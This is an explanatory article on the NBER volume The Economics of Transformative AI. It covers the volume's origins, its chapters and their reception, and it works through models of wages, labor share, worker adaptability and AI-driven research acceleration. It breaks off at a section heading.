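# The Economics of Transformative AI: the NBER conference and volume edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek

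## How the project came about and what the economists were asked to do

*The Economics of Transformative AI* collects sixteen economic studies, each with a critic's comment, about an economy in which machines think at least as well as the best human minds. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia edited it for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and the University of Chicago Press published it in September 2026. The contributors assume such machines exist, without forecasting that they will arrive, and work out what would follow in their own fields.

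### From the 2017 conference to the 2026 book

The NBER is a private, non-profit American research organization founded in 1920. For a conference volume, the organizers invite papers on a theme and assign another economist, the discussant, to criticize each one in a comment published with the paper. At the workshop behind this book, authors were allotted 20 minutes, discussants ten and the audience 20. NBER guidelines prohibit policy recommendations, so authors may calculate the effects of a tax on AI but may not urge a government to adopt one. The NBER's Board of Directors reviews official publications. Working papers circulate for discussion without that review or peer review, according to the notice on one by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025). This matters here because much of the book was public in draft for a year before it appeared in print.

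The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017, and a volume edited by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb followed in 2019. The volume dealt mainly with narrow systems built for one task, such as prediction. At that first conference, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said that the brain is a computer made of meat, with "no magic there", and that he saw few things people could do that computers would not eventually do. Agrawal read from those remarks at the transformative AI conference, held at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025.

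The editors set out a wider programme of nine "grand challenges" in Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Three are standard subjects in economics: growth, innovation and income distribution. The other six are who holds decision-making power, economic rivalry between states, how information spreads, the dangers of AI itself, people's well-being, and the transition to a new economy. *Communications of the ACM* published the agenda in 2026. The NBER dates the book to 4 September 2026. References to a 2025 volume usually mean either the conference drafts or a separate essay collection with the same title, the second volume of Stanford's *Digitalist Papers*. Several of the same economists contributed to that collection (Project Liberty, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*).

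### The assignment

Brynjolfsson opened the workshop by asking participants to "suspend disbelief", as he, Agrawal and Korinek recount in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. Authors were to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists. The phrase comes from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The editors use it to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the world's brightest minds in nearly all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

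Transformative AI is the broader term, for AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the editors have also defined it as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. Highly intelligent machines that firms barely used would fit Amodei's description but not meet this productivity threshold.

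The editors grant that it is uncertain whether such machines can be built, and when. They study the case anyway because its probability is above zero, its consequences would be very large, and institutions change slowly. These reasons justify preparing an analysis, much as a small chance of flooding justifies a flood map, but they don't show how likely such machines are.

The chapters' results are therefore conditional. They describe how wages or growth will behave if AI has certain capabilities and the economy works in a certain way. Such results can expose a contradiction in a popular argument, identify the assumption that drives a conclusion, and point to what statisticians ought to measure. They cannot show that the AI will exist, or when. Two models that assume the same AI can also produce different outcomes if they differ over what else is scarce.

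Four terms recur in the book. *Compute* is the computing capacity available to the economy, in operations per second. A *task-based model* treats output as the product of many tasks, each of which a person or a machine may do. Autor (2024), an MIT economist who helped develop the approach, defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and distinguishes it from skill, a worker's expertise in performing tasks. With this distinction, a machine can take over part of a job without eliminating the job. A *bottleneck* is a task that limits the whole process because other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. If designing a drug takes one year and testing it takes six, a machine that designs drugs instantly shortens the process only from seven years to six. The *labor share* is the part of national income that pays for work, rather than going to owners of capital, land or compute.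 It can fall while pay rises. If national income doubles while the labor share drops from 60 to 40 percent, total pay still grows by a third.

### Sixteen chapters in five parts

The opening chapters of *The Economics of Transformative AI* cover foundations. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb consider a sudden abundance of genius-level workers (chapter 1), Benjamin Jones asks how far AI can speed up research when other steps stay slow (chapter 2), and Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz examine what GDP statistics miss (chapter 3).

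Part II covers markets and firms. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study AI suppliers with market power (4). Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe an economy in which AI agents act as buyers, sellers and contracting parties (5). Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors study what happens to markets when such agents make transactions nearly costless (6). Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamàs examine how companies reorganize once expertise is cheap (7).

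The third part is about workers and welfare. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimate which American workers are both exposed to AI and badly placed to change jobs (8). Pascual Restrepo derives wages in a world where compute can do all work (9). Betsey Stevenson writes about purpose after paid work loses its central place (10). Jens Ludwig and three co-authors propose algorithms that help people make the choices they would endorse on reflection (11).

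Part IV is about knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI strengthens the case for central planning (12). Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan ask how algorithms change scientific method (13). Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet ask whether AI weakens the incentive to produce accurate information (14). In the last part's two chapters, Korinek and Lee Lockwood discuss taxation as labor income shrinks (15), and Charles I. Jones considers how much to spend on reducing existential risk (16).

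### The assignment carried out: "Genius on Demand"

Chapter 1 takes Amodei's phrase most literally. Its conference draft, *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), represents all the questions a firm might face as points on a line from 0 to 1. Only the question at the midpoint has a known answer, and uncertainty about the others grows with their distance *d* from it.

Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, as a paralegal does in one of the draft's examples by applying precedent to an ordinary case. Their answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *d* is the question's distance from existing knowledge and *q* measures how much uncertainty a decision-maker can tolerate. The value reaches zero at *d* = *q*, and beyond that point they do better to say nothing. Geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, but their costs rise with distance, so their answer is worth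 1 − *ηd*², where *η* is the cost parameter. A manager decides who gets which question. While geniuses are scarce, over a wide range of parameters their time is worth most just where routine answers become worthless and a genius's costs are still moderate, so the manager should not simply send them the hardest questions.

Now suppose there is an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which resemble human geniuses except that their cost parameter, *η*<sub>AI</sub>, may be higher. The human advantage over them is (*η*<sub>AI</sub> − *η*)*d*², which grows with distance, so human geniuses move to the most novel questions. In the short run, the manager keeps the routine workers' assignments fixed and gives AI the questions of intermediate novelty and those that nobody answered before. In the long run, the manager reassigns everything, and AI completely displaces routine workers if *η*<sub>AI</sub> ≤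 1/*q*².

That condition is weaker than the draft's abstract suggests. The abstract ties full displacement to AI that approaches human efficiency, but the draft assumes that *q* is below one half, which puts the threshold above 4, and that *η* for human geniuses is at most 4. With *q* = 0.25, the threshold is 16, so an AI with four times the *η* of the least efficient human genius the model allows would still replace every routine worker. Much of the result comes from assuming that AI is unlimited and compute is free.

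The editors also conclude that gains stay small until firms change their workflows. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports a similar argument from a popular essay by Agrawal and Gans, who say firms will need pilots, audits and experiments before they can use abundant genius. The reasoning is plausible, because firms have built their routines so that they rarely need a hard problem solved, and new problem-solvers would then have little to do. But the conclusion does not follow from the draft's equations. If *q* = 0.25, *η*<sub>AI</sub> = 3 and human geniuses are too few to matter, the total value of answers is 0.25 before AI, 0.53 in the short run and 0.75 after the manager reassigns all the work. More than half of the gain comes before any routine worker's assignment changes, because in the model hard questions keep arriving whether or not anyone can answer them. A small short-run gain requires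 the extra assumption that firms are not yet asking those questions.

The discussant, Luis Garicano, objected to something else. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that comparing the cost of a person with the cost of a machine leaves out what happens once AI spreads through the whole economy. The outcome then depends on what remains scarce, and his comment distinguishes three cases:

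- Compute is scarce relative to the problems worth solving. AI works as a co-pilot, and people earn wages because their effort saves valuable compute.
- Compute is plentiful and AI is autonomous, meaning that it can attempt a problem without any human act. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and income flows to whoever owns the scarce opportunities.
- Compute is plentiful but each piece of work still needs a person, for judgment, liability or a physical act. All income goes to labor, and wages bunch together because deep knowledge adds less when free AI is at hand.

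Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems for AI to work on. Creating one has a "packaging cost" *C*, which covers specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If the AI solves a problem worth 1 with probability *z*, entrepreneurs keep creating work as long as *C* is below *z*, and compute earns *z* − *C*, or 0.5 when *z* = 0.8 and *C* = 0.3. Since compute has a price, human time that saves compute has a price too. Mass redundancy therefore requires autonomous AI, more compute than opportunities, and a high cost of defining new opportunities, all together.

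His example is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 software beat them on some benchmarks, yet in 2025 their pay and the demand for them were at record levels. This is good evidence that machines with skill but no autonomy do not displace people, but weaker evidence about the machines in the assignment, which might well be autonomous. The proposition also guarantees only a positive wage, which could still be low, because the price of compute that supports wages falls towards zero as *C* rises towards *z*.

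### Funding, affiliations and reception

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, a large investor in AI, supported the workshop and the NBER initiative behind the book. Two of the editors have disclosure statements on file with the NBER. Agrawal sits on the boards of Genpact and Sanctuary, holds shares in several technology firms and is a paid director of the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. Brynjolfsson runs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which gets some of its funding from industry, and co-founded Workhelix, which advises organizations on AI.

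Other ties date from after the workshop. Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Charles I. Jones co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper on growth and jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, counts both him and Korinek as members of the company's economic team. Koh has written with two Google DeepMind researchers. These ties don't affect the algebra, but they do bear on the choice of premise, which came from the head of an AI company.

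The book attracted hardly any published reviews in its first three months. Its premise has had more attention, mostly from people who were not discussing the book. In October 2026 the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu granted that current models have impressive capabilities but suggested that the laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. Gans (2026) collected their exchange and answered him point by point in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) raises a different objection. It argues that the economy changes when AI agents pass certain thresholds of coordination with one another, and that the skill of a single system is a poor guide to this change, so a data center full of geniuses could leave the economy much as it was.

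The widest public argument followed a statement that all three editors organized with Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement on 13 July with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000. The signatories include Stiglitz, Acemoglu and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They warn in the four-sentence statement that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people. The NBER's rule against recommendations did not apply because the statement was not an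 NBER publication.

Some critics thought it said too little. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, called it a request for research funding that also helped the industry keep up public excitement. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economics writer Noah Smith said he refused to sign because he did not want to endorse policies nobody had yet specified.

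Smith's larger complaint was about steering. He argued that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or assist them, and that James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author, objected on similar grounds in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* and rewrote the letter's ending to call for the capacity to respond quickly. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution blamed preemptive government direction for killing technology in Europe, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Acemoglu, who had helped revise the text, replied that pursuing artificial general intelligence is itself a direction, and one that displaces people from meaningful work.

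Both sides cited employment data. Smith and McAfee pointed to steady overall employment and to firms that hire more after adopting AI. Brynjolfsson's payroll tracker shows jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. The two findings are compatible, because a fall within one age group may not show up in a national total. It is less clear which occupations are "exposed". In Lichtenberg (2026), *‘We are driving in the fog’*, the economist Torsten Slok compares five measures of exposure and finds that they differ most on the occupations that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

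## Wages and the labor share when compute can do all work

Garicano's objection to chapter 1 was that wages depend on what remains scarce once AI has spread through the economy. In chapter 9, compute remains scarce. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what people would earn if machines could do every job. He finds that wages stay positive and are on average higher than they would be without AI, while labor's share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo, a Yale economist who studies automation, has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

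### Two premises and two kinds of work

The first premise is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. Each task has a compute requirement *α*, the amount of compute needed to match one unit of human work. *α* is infinite until someone learns how to automate the task. Under AGI it is finite for every task but may still be enormous, so a firm may be able to automate a job but have no reason to. The second premise is that the total stock of compute, *Q*, grows without limit.

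Restrepo includes physical work by letting *Q* stand for a bundle of compute and energy that also runs machines. He also includes social work, arguing that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He suggests that few patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless system that emulates the best therapists in the world. If such a system takes a great deal of compute, therapy has a high *α*.

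He then divides work into bottlenecks and supplementary work. Work is a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or its marginal value. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, science, logistics and national security. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising without limit. His examples include arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

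Restrepo's vocabulary confused people at the conference, where supplementary work was still called "accessory work". Participants also wanted a different word for "bottleneck", according to Benzell and Fradkin in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast. Most participants used "bottleneck" for a small step at which an automated process still needs a person, while Restrepo uses it for work the economy needs ever more of, whether people or machines do it.

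### Why people do not keep the bottlenecks

Restrepo's first result is that machines eventually work on every bottleneck. This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two countries gain from trade if each specializes in what it is relatively efficient at making, even when one is better at everything. In his conference slides, Restrepo imagines AI baking bread while people make wine.

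The arrangement breaks down because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not. As bread piles up and the supply of wine stays fixed, an extra bottle of wine becomes ever more valuable. Eventually it is worth more than the bread that the same compute could have produced, so firms use machines to make wine too. Supplementary work can avoid automation because its value does not keep rising. Ricardo's principle still holds, since it requires only one of the two partners to specialize. When a very large country trades with a small one, for example, the large country makes both goods.

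### From output to wages

Once machines work on every task, a person who does one unit of a task frees *α* units of compute for use elsewhere. The economy then has, in effect, a single pool of resources: the compute it owns plus the compute its workers save. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), so output is proportional to the pool. People add most by doing the most compute-hungry task they are able to do, and the requirement of that task is their skill's *compute-equivalent*, or CEU. If *H* is the number of people with each skill and all work is a bottleneck, output is

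*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ CEU × *H*),

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute and the sum runs over all skills. Each worker therefore earns *A* × CEU, the value of the compute they save.

To illustrate the formula, suppose output is the square root of bread times wine, and ten workers can each make either. Matching one baker's work takes 1 unit of compute, and matching one winemaker's takes 4.

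| Situation | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| AGI, 60 units of compute | 25 | 1 | 40% |
| AGI, 3,960 units of compute | 1,000 | 1 | 1% |

With AGI, all ten workers make wine, which saves 40 units of compute, and *A* is one quarter. Output grows fortyfold between the last two rows, but the wage stays the same. Before AGI, compute and labor make each other more valuable, so wages rise as the stock of machines grows. After AGI, their contributions to output are simply added together, so more compute no longer raises wages. Better algorithms would not raise the wage either. If the compute needed for every task halved, *A* would double and the wage would still be 1.

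People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than *A* × CEU, because at any higher wage it would be cheaper to automate their jobs. Their employment is stable, but their pay does not rise. Output meanwhile grows as fast as compute, or faster if AGI also does scientific research, which Restrepo considers in an extension.

### How far the labor share could fall

Under the formula, labor's share of income can be no more than the compute-equivalent of all workers divided by the sum of that amount and machine compute, *Q*. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 10¹⁷ each, 8 billion people are equivalent to 8×10²⁶ operations per second. The labor share can be at most 50 percent when machines reach that total, and at most about 1 percent when they reach a hundred times as much.

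Restrepo's figure for existing compute, 10²¹ operations per second, is now out of date. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a July 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest sites account for the equivalent of 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so total compute is about 9×10²² operations per second, or 90 times Restrepo's figure. This estimate may be too high, since the 12 million includes sites under construction. In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at just over 15 million.

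Even the higher estimate would have to grow about 9,000-fold to reach 8×10²⁶. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If chip factories and power supplies could keep up with that rate, the gap would close in about eight years, and the 1 percent bound would follow four years later.

These dates depend heavily on the assumption, which is not part of the model, that matching a worker takes as much compute as a brain uses. The relevant amount is the compute a machine would need for the worker's most demanding task, which depends on the software. If good software needed a thousandth of the compute a brain uses, the world would already be within a factor of ten of the 50 percent mark.

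### Work that only people can do

The discussants Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the first premise in *Discussion*. They point to professional sport, where spectators pay partly to see human struggle and no amount of compute replaces an athlete. They think output could still grow without limit if machines can do a large enough subset of tasks. The conclusion about the labor share depends more on the premise. If customers in the example accepted only wine made by people, labor would keep half of all income however much compute there was.

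Restrepo anticipated the objection in his slides. He argues that sport competes with AI-generated entertainment, and that it is hard to think of anything with purely cultural value that an economy needs ever more of. Even an art that everyone considered infinitely valuable would support rising wages only for a select few. Benzell's counterexample is a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family, a payment no machine can receive. Fradkin could imagine a virtual priest. The labor share depends on how much people with vastly higher incomes would spend on human-made services, and neither side has evidence on that.

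The assumption of constant returns is open to doubt for a related reason. Restrepo uses one function to describe both how work produces goods and how goods produce welfare. Thompson and colleagues note that as people grow richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment, a shift that constant returns rule out. They also mention goods valued for status, and materials such as rare earths that no amount of work can create.

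### Would workers end up poorer?

Restrepo argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and produced exactly as people did before. Their output would equal their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. Competitive markets already maximize output, so the move cannot increase it, and current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. This result applies to workers as a group, and workers with some skills can still earn less than before.

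Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production also needs land or energy in limited supply. The zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for farmland and electricity, and its members could no longer live as before. He answers that AGI would help expand these supplies, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. A rise in that total would do little for a worker who owns no land. Fradkin called the zone "a ridiculous argument", and Benzell objected that a powerful AI might use up the wood before people could gather any.

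Thompson and colleagues further object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all. Workers today are somewhere in between, and moving to full automation could leave them worse off. Thompson's group also doubts that people would still earn the value of what they add if the shareholders of AGI firms held overwhelming political power. Restrepo mentions universal income and public claims on compute as ways to share the gains.

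### Smooth and jagged paths

Whether the last stretch hurts workers depends on what limits automation. On Restrepo's smooth path, firms know how to automate a task long before they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. As compute accumulates, workers gradually move out of the tasks that machines take over. Pay for a particular skill may fall for a while, but total wages rise throughout. In the bread-and-wine economy, the wage rises from 0.5 to 1 as compute reaches 40 units, then stays there.

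On the jagged path, compute is plentiful and progress is limited by algorithms, so firms automate each task as soon as somebody discovers how. Suppose there are 3,960 units of compute and AI can bake but cannot yet make wine. Wine is so scarce that winemakers earn about 10. When AI learns to make wine, their wage immediately drops to 1, although output grows fivefold. Restrepo proves that the wage for every skill drops suddenly like this when its last task is automated. The winemakers' final wage is still double what it would be without any AI, as his theorem requires, but it is a tenth of what they earned just before winemaking was automated. This supports the discussants' complaint about the baseline.

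Restrepo treats the two paths as extremes. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with some tasks automated only once algorithms improve and others only once compute gets cheaper. They think compute could take a long time to become cheap enough, because annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that for many of them, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

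Another piece of their evidence is out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether a system can work out and apply unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score was 16 percent and the human average 62. They wrote that closing such a gap could take many orders of magnitude more compute and greatly postpone AGI. Grok 4 achieved the 16 percent, at $2 to $4 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. As of 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent, with the best Google and Anthropic models close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed the human average by June 2026, with 89.2 percent, about ten months after the discussants looked up the score. At the growth rate Emberson found, the world's compute less than tripled in that time. Some work may still be too expensive to automate for years, but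 a low score on a reasoning test is poor evidence of which work that is.

### Odds and headlines

Restrepo's theorems describe a limit without dating it, so they settle little about any particular century. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, the latter an author in the volume, offered informed guesses about the first hundred years after AGI. Benzell gave a better than 90 percent chance that the labor share falls from about 60 percent today to between 5 and 20 percent, but a less than 10 percent chance that it drops below 1 percent. He put the chance that average real wages are higher than today at 70 percent, and Fradkin put it at 80 percent. Benzell moved by only one percentage point after reading the paper.

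The press treated the paper as more of a forecast than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, wrote in *Fortune* that most human work would survive because it is not important enough to replace. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and his model does not determine how much work is supplementary. Lichtenberg also gives 10¹⁸ operations per second as the combined power of all human brains, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for one brain. If Lichtenberg's version were right, the 10²¹ operations in the paper would already cap the labor share at 0.1 percent. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, read the same results as good news about abundance.

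### Which American workers could adapt

For someone on a jagged path, a theorem about total wages matters less than the chance of finding another job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, the volume's chapter 8, estimate who is well placed to do so. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations and 95.9 percent of the US workforce. It has four components:

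- savings, measured as median wealth without homes, businesses and vehicles, and after unsecured debts
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- the density of employment in the places where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

Manning and Aguirre standardize the four measures, average them with equal weights and rank occupations by the result. They compare this ranking with an existing measure of exposure, which is based on the share of an occupation's tasks that GPT-4-generation language models could greatly speed up.

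AI exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated, at 0.502, mainly because people in exposed occupations tend to have more savings. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as marketing managers and financial analysts. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 percent of the sample, are in both the most exposed quarter and the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. (This figure is from the chapter's January 2026 version; the editors' introduction gives 7.2 million.) About five million of these workers are general office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries. The group's share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

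The count depends on the cut-off for adaptive capacity. Interpreters and translators have the highest exposure of any occupation on the authors' list of vulnerable jobs, at 82 percent, but they are left out of the group because their adaptive capacity is at the 29th percentile, above the cut-off at the 25th. Raising the cut-off to about the 30th percentile would add them, along with nearly a million receptionists and some 300,000 other workers.

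In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, Papanikolaou (2025) accepts the chapter's question but doubts its measures. He stresses that being exposed to AI is not the same as being displaced by it. When AI takes over a few of an occupation's tasks, workers can shift their time to the rest, and demand for them may even rise. But his study with Kogan, Schmidt and Seegmiller found that, from 1980 to 2010, technologies that raised demand for an occupation still lowered the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants gained. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers, which makes well-paid professionals' high scores for adaptive capacity less reassuring. Papanikolaou would also like to see a version of the measure that counts housing wealth, and weights based on evidence about what protects people who lose their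 jobs.

Papanikolaou is more optimistic about displacement in his later work with Chequer, Herkenhoff and others. *Labor, Despite AI* simulates twenty years of improving AI, in which exposure rises ninefold and adoption costs fall 90 percent. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent because workers retrain. They estimate that labor and AI are strong complements, whereas in Restrepo's limit a machine can replace a worker in any task. Manning and Aguirre concede that their index would be less informative in such a world, because transferable skills would be worth much less if AI made them redundant across many occupations at once.

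## How much AI could speed up research and growth

Restrepo's wage results assume that technology other than AI stays fixed. Over the long run, incomes have risen mainly because people found better ways of doing things, so AI that speeds up research could matter more for growth than AI that does existing jobs. In the volume's chapter 2, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, examines how large the speed-up could be. He finds that even infinitely capable machines add little if they can do only a small part of the work.

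### Share, skill and bottlenecks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, such as framing a question, running an experiment and writing up the result. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress, and its pace depends on three quantities:

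- the share of tasks that machines do
- how productive machines are at those tasks
- the strength of the bottlenecks, written *θ*, which measures how far the slower tasks hold back the whole

The value of *θ* determines how the tasks are averaged. At *θ* = 1 the result is an ordinary average, so strong performance on one task makes up for weak performance on another. At *θ* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

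Jones mostly uses *θ* = −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated roughly that value for the median of several hundred scientific and technological fields. Their study looked at differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

### What a tenfold speed-up requires

Researchers' pay takes up about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, and equipment, buildings and materials take the rest. Jones often treats that whole remaining third as spending on machines. Suppose the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks no longer hold anything up, and dropping them from the harmonic mean raises it 1.5 times. They also cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other tasks and get 1.5 times as much of each. Progress speeds up by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. More generally, with infinitely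 capable machines and *θ* = −1,

speed-up = 1/*r*²,

where *r* is the share of today's budget that pays for tasks those machines cannot do. All four of Jones's main examples follow from this rule.

| Tasks that infinitely capable machines do | *r* | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of those, plus 25% of people's tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
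| All of those, plus 90% of people's tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, because the growth rate rose roughly 10- to 20-fold with the Industrial Revolution. A tenfold speed-up requires *r* to be no more than 0.316. Since people's tasks account for two thirds of the budget, people can keep at most 0.316 ÷ 0.667, or about 47 percent, of the tasks they do now. The limit falls to about 40 percent if machines become only 100 times more productive, and to about 20 percent if they become only ten times more productive. Amodei's data center full of geniuses would therefore fall short of Jones's threshold if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

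The 47 percent figure is generous in assuming that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive too. If AI can do only half of today's machine tasks, the other half still takes a sixth of the budget, and people can keep only about 22 percent of their tasks. The 225-fold speed-up in the table would shrink to about 18-fold. With weaker bottlenecks (*θ* = −1/2, which Jones also considers), people could keep about 70 percent of their tasks if all machines were infinitely capable.

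Extending machines to more tasks would also have a limited effect by itself. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today. If they took over the rest without becoming more productive, progress would again be only 2.25 times faster. These multiples describe only the initial jump. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and Jones expects the later effect on growth rates to be smaller, both for the economy and for computer chips.

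### Hall's comment and the double bottleneck

According to Jones, the discussant, economist Bronwyn Hall (2025), commented that computers vastly improved some key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks for them. This is a problem for the formula, which assumes a fixed list of tasks. If AI produces a thousand candidate theories and physicists have to decide which to test, *r* can rise again after automation has lowered it. Jones gives a similar example from economics. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but the understanding of economics has not advanced at a comparable rate.

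He also argues that the economy as a whole faces a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back total productivity, since people need the output of all of them. Health is similar, in that someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia. Economic growth would speed up tenfold only if AI overcame the bottlenecks in a large share of all research fields.

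Much smaller accelerations would still matter. US productivity has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, and a 1.44-fold speed-up would raise that to 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, living standards would rise nearly 50-fold, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate.

### If compute does all the science

Restrepo extends his AGI premise to research, so that compute can do every kind of scientific work, and assumes that the stock of compute grows at a constant rate *g*<sub>Q</sub>. Technology, *Z*, multiplies the output of everything else. Its growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by *Z*<sup>β</sup>, where *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

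Once machines do the research, research effort grows as fast as compute. Technology can grow steadily only if *Z*<sup>β</sup> keeps pace, so its growth rate settles at *g*<sub>Q</sub>/*β*. Output is proportional to technology times compute, and therefore grows at

*g*<sub>Y</sub> = *g*<sub>Q</sub>(1 + 1/*β*).

If *β* is 3.1, a common estimate for the United States, and compute grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by about 13 percent. With these numbers and conventional assumptions about how people value future consumption (a 2 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility), an efficient economy in Restrepo's model would devote about a fifth of its compute to science. By comparison, research and development now takes roughly 3 percent of the economy.

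Jones and Restrepo agree that research has bottlenecks, and Restrepo treats every scientific task as one. They differ over whether there are some research tasks that machines will never be able to do. If there are none, *r* is zero and Jones's formula has no ceiling either.

Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, because that would require explosive growth in compute. But his model rules that out by taking the growth of compute as given, so better technology never helps anyone build data centers faster. If the economy instead invested a constant share of output in compute, each advance in technology would speed up the growth of compute, and output growth would keep accelerating. Even without this feedback, if compute grew at the recent rate for AI computing capacity, about 3.3-fold a year, output in the model would grow almost fivefold a year. But Restrepo's "compute" also has to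 include the energy and machinery for physical work, which nobody can expand that fast.

### Mathematics and drug development as tests

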